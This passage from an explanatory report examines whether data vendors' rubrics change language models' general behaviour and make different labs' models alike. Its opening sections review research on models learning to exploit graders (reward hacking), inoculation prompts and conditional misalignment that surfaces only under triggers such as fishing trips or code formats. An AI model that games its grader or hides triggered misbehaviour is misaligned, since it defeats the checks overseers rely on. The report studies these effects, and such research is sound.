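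Anthropic found three measures that helped: closing the loopholes, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns the exploit, but it doesn't learn it as breaking a rule. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such a prompt misbehaved about as little as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in theirs.

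A lab can add an inoculation prompt to any environment it buys, so if two labs train on the same faulty environment, the side effects could appear in only one lab's model.

To prepare a model for reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described exploiting graders as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then endorsed this view, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than models trained without those documents. Its four runs had combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated opinions can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change its behaviour.

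Other remedies can conceal a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to imitate a set of recipes. The harmful ones, 20% of the set, all involved fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good chat answers. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt specified a code format for the answer. Insecure code had some effect even at 5% of the mix.

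Further training on 10,000 good examples didn't remove the problem, and inoculation prompts could become triggers. Training on the model's own answers reduced the effect without eliminating it. All these models learned by imitation, so the figures may not apply to reinforcement learning.

Still, the pattern matters for bought data, which is usually a small part of what a lab trains on. If a model did learn from Turing's pillow company that overwork is normal, it might show this only when working in something that looked like an office, and ordinary chat questions would not reveal it. A researcher looking for a vendor's influence should therefore include prompts that resemble the vendor's products as well as prompts that don't.

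### Length, tone and refusals

Very few studies examine whether rubric training changes a model's style on unrelated prompts. The survey of rubric research by Chen and colleagues has chapters on training and reliability but no section on this. Most of the available evidence comes from studies of other questions.

Results on answer length conflict, even for prompts like those used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on medical rubrics made answers more complete and less concise. Rao and Callison-Burch found that training on the AdvancedIF rubrics shortened the average answer by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733. An instruction-following rubric may penalise a model for exceeding a word limit, while a medical rubric mostly gives credit for including information. Training on rubrics therefore won't necessarily make a lab's model wordier.

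*RubricArmor* comes closer to comparing two rubric writers. It trained the same models on about 2,000 real user queries, using rubrics from several rubric-writing methods. On one small Qwen model, a rival method called ChasingTail won more comparisons at first, but fell behind RubricArmor once the researchers controlled for length and style. Some of ChasingTail's wins had evidently come from longer or more heavily formatted answers. Two sets of rubrics for the same queries therefore gave the same base model different styles. But language models wrote both sets, and the test questions were general requests much like the training queries.

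The type of reward can also affect how fully a model answers outside its training tasks. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compared rewards for factual accuracy with rubrics that specified what an answer should contain. Models trained only on accuracy did worst on tasks outside the training set, and the researchers suspect that strict accuracy rewards push a model's long-form style towards something like refusal. Training only on the rubrics gave the best results on those outside tasks but made models much less accurate on the original ones. Combining the two rewards improved performance on both. Strict accuracy rewards did more damage to a DeepSeek model than to a Qwen one, so two labs could apply the same reward and see different side effects.

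Rubrics can change refusals when they are designed to. In *RUBAS* (2026), safety rubrics made three models safer as agents without reducing their ability to use tools. But the rubrics targeted safety, so the result is little evidence about effects on other behaviour.

The best-documented spread of a style is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them when training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but later training spread the habit to other answers.

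The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The habit spread to other responses but stayed far stronger where OpenAI had rewarded it. A vendor's preference for caveats or covering notes might spread in the same way and be much harder to spot, because these don't seem odd in an answer.

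Murray and colleagues traced several such habits to particular data in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). Developers assemble post-training data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never audit the whole. One habit was disputing true claims. The training data contained many examples of rejecting false claims, and the model had learned to reject claims too readily. Removing those examples, or adding others that accepted true claims, reduced the habit.

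This is a reason to be cautious about one of Surge's success stories. In a conversation where Qwen3-4B had correctly placed the volcano Olympus Mons on Mars, the user later put it on Venus. The untrained model accepted the error in all four runs, while the trained model corrected it in all four. Surge chose this example because the difference was clear, but it doesn't report how often the trained model corrects users who are right. If several labs bought the same prompts, their models might become more honest, more argumentative, or both.

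### The outlook of the people who write the rubrics

Jose and Stastny ran one of the few experiments that connect a reward to moral reasoning. They gave Llama-3.3-70B moral questions and counted how often it justified its answers by consequences instead of, for example, duties. Learning to exploit a grader made no meaningful difference. They then trained another copy on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described grader-exploiting models the way people might describe consequentialists. The documents alone also had little effect, but when that copy then learned to exploit the grader, it gave consequentialist reasons significantly more often.

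A reward for one kind of behaviour can therefore shift moral reasoning on unrelated questions, at least when earlier training has linked the two. Ordinary text may already contain such links, since it often describes how bankers and lawyers think. A model rewarded for working like a banker might take on some of the attitudes that go with the job, though this is a guess. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a profession's rubrics and then examined its values on other subjects.

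There is fair evidence that some skills carry over to other tasks, and mixed evidence that cheating leads to other misbehaviour. No one has tested whether a banker's preference for a single figure, a lawyer's caution or a physician's view of how much a patient should decide also carries over.

A fairly small experiment could test whether a vendor's rubrics change behaviour beyond the task, since Surge noticeably changed a small model with about 900 prompts. Two vendors would each have their experts write rubrics for the same two sets of tasks. Researchers would train several copies of one base model on each of the four combinations of vendor and task set, using the same judge throughout, and then ask every copy the same unrelated questions about money, health and family disputes. If copies trained on different task sets answered more alike when their rubrics came from the same vendor than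 when they came from different vendors, the vendor's conventions would be affecting the models' general behaviour.

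## Whether models are growing alike, and whether vendors could be the cause

If vendors give different labs the same rewards, those labs' models should be more alike than they otherwise would be. Researchers have found considerable similarity, but they compared finished models without knowing which vendors had supplied the labs. The similarity could therefore come from vendors or from anything else the labs share, such as the web pages their base models were trained on.

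### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. If two independent models each answer 90% of questions correctly, both will be right on about 81% of them. Researchers therefore focus mostly on mistakes, where models have more ways to differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a score that allows for accuracy:

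$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance they would agree on about 65% of the questions, nearly all of them questions that both got right. If they actually agree on 75%, the score is about 0.28. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in each option.

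Goel and colleagues found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They also had nine models judge 39 models' answers to hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A lab that uses another company's model to grade answers against its rubrics may therefore be rewarding answers that resemble that model's own.

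Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13%.

The researchers then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On the Stanford leaderboard, coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more, and they estimated that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added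 7.6.

Two models from the same company usually share vendors, staff and data, among other things. If all of these together add so little similarity, a shared vendor alone probably adds even less, at least on exam questions. A vendor's preferences might matter more on questions of judgement. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies. Being from the same company made no significant difference.

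Outsiders don't know everything that two labs' models have in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

### How much agreement to expect

Correlations are even higher for forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models overestimated the events' probabilities, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

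Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself. If an event surprises everyone, every sensible forecaster will have a large error in the same direction, whether or not they have anything in common.

Exam questions have the same problem, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan pointed out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (February 2026). Suppose two models each get 95% of the questions right in the easy half of a test and 25% right in the hard half, so each scores 60% overall. A baseline that uses only the overall scores predicts that the models will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of questions. But two independent models would match on 76.5%, because both usually succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones.

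Jo and colleagues therefore used a formula from educational testing that takes difficulty into account:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on question } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. When they applied this baseline to data from the same two leaderboards, the excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

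That doesn't establish that the models are independent, because the formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own results. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, because the formula counts a question that all the models fail as hard rather than as a shared blind spot. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

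So we can't tell from a figure such as 60% alone whether models are too much alike. It is more useful to ask whether pairs of models that share one particular thing, such as a vendor, agree more than pairs that don't.

### Oak, hammer and serendipity

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, examined answers to 26,000 open-ended questions, which have no wrong answers to compare. According to Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026), the study found that models repeated themselves and, more strikingly, gave answers like those of other models. Judge models and reward models also preferred the most common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues later found a baseline problem here too: 20 to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers were similar enough to pass the study's threshold. Some convergence remained after they allowed for this.

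Parikh avoided the problem by asking for single words, which either match or don't. The census began with 44 models in July 2026 and had grown to 105 from more than twenty labs by October. Each model got 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually repeated eight times. Oak made up 95% of all answers about trees, and hammer 95% of answers about tools. When asked just to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

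People's answers vary more. In an American study from around 2004, only 31% of students named oak first when they listed trees. Across the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers on average and 36% of people's. Even when models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. When asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

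Each model also gets a score, which is the average of

$$-\log_2(\text{share of other models' answers that match})$$

with a small adjustment for answers that nobody else gave. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, at 1.00, and the small model Phi-4 the least, at 5.30. Some of the conformity depends on settings. In 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 without reasoning and 1.54 with the usual settings.

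Evidence that models are growing more alike is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Parikh's census, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, but several recent Claude models became less so. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, he found no significant trend across the major developers as a whole.

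Vendors probably aren't responsible for oak, since no lab has much reason to buy a rubric that rewards it. The dates also count against expert rubrics as the main cause of the earlier findings. The studies of mistakes came out in February and June 2025, before rubric-based rewards became widespread, and Spiro's forecasters were GPT-4o-era models. Vendors could still have had an earlier effect, because Scale and Surge were already supplying several labs with human comparisons of answers.

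Values are closer to what a vendor might influence. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the value behind each option, and then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose between the options. All three tended to put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. Three models with unrelated preferences would rank any two values in the same order one time in four, so this could be a coincidence, but the pattern held across the forums. Parikh also cites a Center for AI Safety dashboard that shows nearly identical rankings across models forced to choose between options.

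These are common preferences, but neither comparison shows where they came from.

### What base models already prefer

Rubric rewards come late in training, so similarity that appears earlier must have another cause. To find when answers converge, Fortier, Chen and West's *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) followed two OLMo 3 models and two Tülu 3 models, all open, through three stages of post-training: imitation of example answers, training on ranked pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

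At each stage, the models answered 100 open-ended questions from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times each. The researchers used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. After the imitation stage, for most questions, each model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7. The later stages raised this only slightly.

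The imitation stage could have created this convergence or revealed a convergence that was already there. To find out, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that showed the format. None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model still tended to use the same image for a given topic in four of the five cases, such as a river for time.

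They then tried to change the favourite images by adding one example for each topic. When the example used an image that the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When the example used the model's sixth most common image, it appeared in 1 to 12%. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

Even base models strongly favoured particular metaphors when the prompt began like a chatbot's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help." Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. Fortier and colleagues conclude that early post-training reveals and strengthens convergence that base models already contain.

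If that held for all habits, vendors would explain little of the similarity between models. But the study mostly measures how much a model repeats itself, not how much it resembles other models. A model that always says "river" and one that always says "thief" are both repetitive but unlike each other. The study also found that an implausible metaphor did take hold when repeated five to seven times. A vendor that uses one template for thousands of tasks repeats its conventions far more often than that.

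Parikh's census measures similarity between models more directly and points to the same stage. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after the imitation stage, then to 57% by the end of reinforcement learning. Part of the early rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities the base model gave to the most common answers, the single most common one already had the highest probability in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

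"Serendipity" is a partial exception. The OLMo base model never gave it in 199 attempts, but after the imitation stage it made up 14% of answers. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. But in one part of the data, an invented random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a small amount of post-training data could give a model a new default. If so, a vendor's data could do the same.

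Reinforcement learning later cut the word's share to 2%. We shouldn't conclude from this that rewards make little difference to how alike models are, because the open models that Fortier and colleagues followed learned from verifiable rewards at that stage, and training heavily on one vendor's rubrics could have a different effect.

### The same preferences on different base models

Two labs' models can also remain different after learning from the same judgments because they started from different base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave to every word in its vocabulary.

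Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom". Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The base models showed the same difference before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings, on each of two sets of human preferences. One set had about 77,000 comparisons, and they used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the other. With the first set, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The choice of set made little difference. More data helped, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap. In a further test with models based on Qwen, even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap with Llama or Gemma.

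This is the closest published experiment to a test of the vendor explanation, and it offers only modest support. Training on the same preference data made the reward models more alike, but the base model still mattered. Two labs that bought the same comparisons from Surge could therefore still reward different values if they built their reward models on different base models. However, the experiment used small models and one-word answers. It also used general comparisons, which leave more for the reward model to infer than explicit criteria do.

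Christian and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues can both be right, even though one study traces differences between models to their base models and the other traces convergence to them. Base models share some preferences and differ in others. For example, Llama, OLMo and Qwen all described language as a bridge, but they differed on whether time was a river or a thief.

### Shared text and distillation

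Labs train their base models on many of the same web pages, which is a theoretical reason to expect the models to share blind spots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how a gap in shared data can make every model fail on the same case. Suppose one example in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and a training set contains 1,000 examples. The set has a 37% chance of including none of the rare kind. If five developers all train on a set with this gap, all five models may fail on such cases. The chance that five separately collected sets all lack the rare kind is only about 0.7%.

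Cohen and colleagues distinguish this from failures that depend on random choices during training. Retraining on the same data can fix those failures but not this one. The same reasoning would apply to labs that used one vendor's experts if those experts all overlooked the same thing.

Spiro found signs that models had picked up people's mistakes from text. Before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus forecasters were too confident or too cautious about roughly the same topics as the models later were (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation covers only five topics, so it is suggestive at best.

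Another possible cause is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which can pass on habits that nobody chose to reward. DeepSeek's V3-0324 chat model, trained partly on the outputs of DeepSeek's own reasoning model, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories. But distillation doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek's later V3.2 also had such outputs in its history, yet it gave the third least conventional answers of the 105 models.

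If one lab distilled another's model, it could also acquire a vendor's conventions without buying from the vendor. Suppose a lab's model learned from Mercor's rubrics to give one valuation instead of two, and a competitor trained its own model on that model's financial reports. The competitor's model might learn the habit too. One way to tell distillation from a common vendor would be to compare the models' trivial habits, such as word choice. A distilled model would probably share some of these with the original as well as its professional habits, whereas a finance rubric should mostly affect how a model does finance.

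### Large differences remain

Models from the same company can differ from each other more than models from competing companies do, as these scores from Parikh's census show. Higher scores mean less conventional answers.

| Model | Developer | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 2.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 1.20 |
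| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 1.20 |

Google's older and newer models are 0.91 bits apart, while the other three are within 0.1 bits of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models of the same generation can also differ. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs and scored 1.76 overall, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19. The company that made a model, let alone the vendors that supplied it, would therefore be a poor guide to how conventional the model's answers are.

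These differences are only modest evidence against the idea that shared vendors have given all leading models the same character, because the census doesn't cover tone, style or behavior. But models also behave differently on long tasks. In Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually searched a project's old messages for context, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 rarely did. Neither comparison rules out a narrower vendor effect, such as a shared habit of adding a covering note.

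Later training can also make a model less like the others. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Much of the gap between their scores arose because V3.2 varied its answers more, and the gap narrowed when Parikh asked for each model's most likely answer.

### Two base models and two vendors

The two-vendor experiment described above used a single base model. Adding a second base model would separate the effect of vendors from the effect of base models. Vendors A and B would write rubrics for the same tasks, and researchers would train base models 1 and 2 with each vendor's rubrics, producing four kinds of model: 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B.

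They would then ask all the models the same new questions and score how similar each pair's answers were. The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| What the pair shares | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | 1A and 2A; 1B and 2B | 0.46 |
| Base model only | 1A and 1B; 2A and 2B | 0.70 |
| Neither | 1A and 2B; 1B and 2A | 0.40 |

Here a shared vendor adds 0.06 and a shared base model adds 0.30. Using pairs that share neither as the baseline largely avoids the problem Jo and colleagues identified, because hard or obvious questions would make all pairs more alike, not just those with a common vendor.

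Five copies of each kind would give 20 models, with 50 pairs in each row of the table. Each vendor could also use two separate teams of experts. If models trained on different teams' rubrics were more alike when both teams worked for the same vendor, the cause would be something the vendor does, such as its template or quality checks, rather than the taste of a few experts.

A positive result would show that a vendor can make models more alike, but not how much vendors have done so in commercial models. In this experiment, all the reward would come from one vendor's rubrics, whereas a large lab mixes them with many other rewards. The researchers could get closer to real conditions by using the vendor's rubrics for only a tenth of the tasks.

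Public models are a poor substitute for this experiment because the leading labs share so many vendors that almost no pair can serve as a control. Even with good customer lists, comparing individual pairs would have little statistical power. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models in the census for shared rare answers and couldn't confirm a special resemblance in any single pair. The resemblance between models of the same family appeared only when Parikh pooled the pairs.

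### What Meta's pause could show

Meta's break with Mercor after the data breach in spring 2026 is closer to a controlled comparison. Meta left because of a security failure and, as far as anyone knows, not because it wanted different data. When a lab changes vendors to get different training material, the vendor's effect is harder to isolate because the lab's models would probably change anyway.

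Researchers could compare Meta's models with those of labs that stayed with Mercor, before and after the pause. Suppose the similarity between Meta's models and the others fell from 0.50 to 0.47, while the similarity among the other labs' models rose from 0.50 to 0.53. Meta's models would have drifted away by 0.06 relative to the rest. The case for a vendor effect would be stronger if the drift appeared mainly in the kinds of work Mercor sells, such as finance and law, and hardly at all in answers about unrelated topics, such as trees.

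If no such drift appeared, the result would be hard to interpret. Meta could keep using the rubrics it had already bought, and much of the training for models released soon after the pause had probably happened before it. Meta may also have replaced one shared vendor with another by moving the work to Surge, which supplies its competitors too.

Even a clear drift wouldn't prove that Mercor had been the cause. Labs change their base models, staff and training methods all the time, and with only one lab leaving, researchers couldn't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of losing a vendor. They would also need to know when each model's training data was fixed, which labs rarely disclose. The pause could therefore supplement a controlled experiment but not replace it.

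### Whether likeness does harm

Concern that models are growing alike draws on a theory of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled it in 2021 with two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that both firms share. Each does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other does. Yet the two people hired can be worse on average than if each firm had used its own ranking, because two independent rankings contain more information than one.

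Labs could be in a similar position. Each might sensibly buy from the best vendor, but their models would make more varied mistakes if the labs bought from different vendors.

Kim and colleagues used real CVs to measure a related risk, that an applicant gets no interview at any firm. They imagined 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings were random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% would get none.

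Raghavan has since argued that the harm is smaller than many fear. Hedden and Raghavan point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (April 2026) that firms have a limited number of jobs to fill. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90. A shared system can change who those ten are and how many people get interviews, but it doesn't reduce the number of jobs.

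They accept that many systems together can hold more information than one, but argue that a shared system can pool that information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a single ranking that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best people. Separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse. Firms can also benefit from finding good candidates whom a shared ranking misses, which limits how bad a monoculture can get.

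Hedden and Raghavan take one objection more seriously. If everyone follows the same recommendations, a good option that starts with a run of bad luck may never get another chance. Separate groups are more likely to keep trying it, so together they learn more. Hedden and Raghavan found in hiring simulations that a pooled system did about as well as separate ones, but they concede that pooling may be impractical.

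A vendor with hundreds of experts might come close to a pooled system, and write better rubrics than any lab could alone, if its rubrics preserve the experts' different views. If one template or reviewer settles every disagreement the same way, customers get something closer to a single opinion.

The argument about jobs is also less reassuring when applied to advice. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, so firms with the same ranking still have to choose different people, but any number of users can receive the same bad valuation. Asking a second chatbot to check the first helps little if both have learned to leave out the same thing. Labs that use one model to check another's work face the same problem, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the checker may even rate an answer higher because it contains the kind of mistake the checker would have made.
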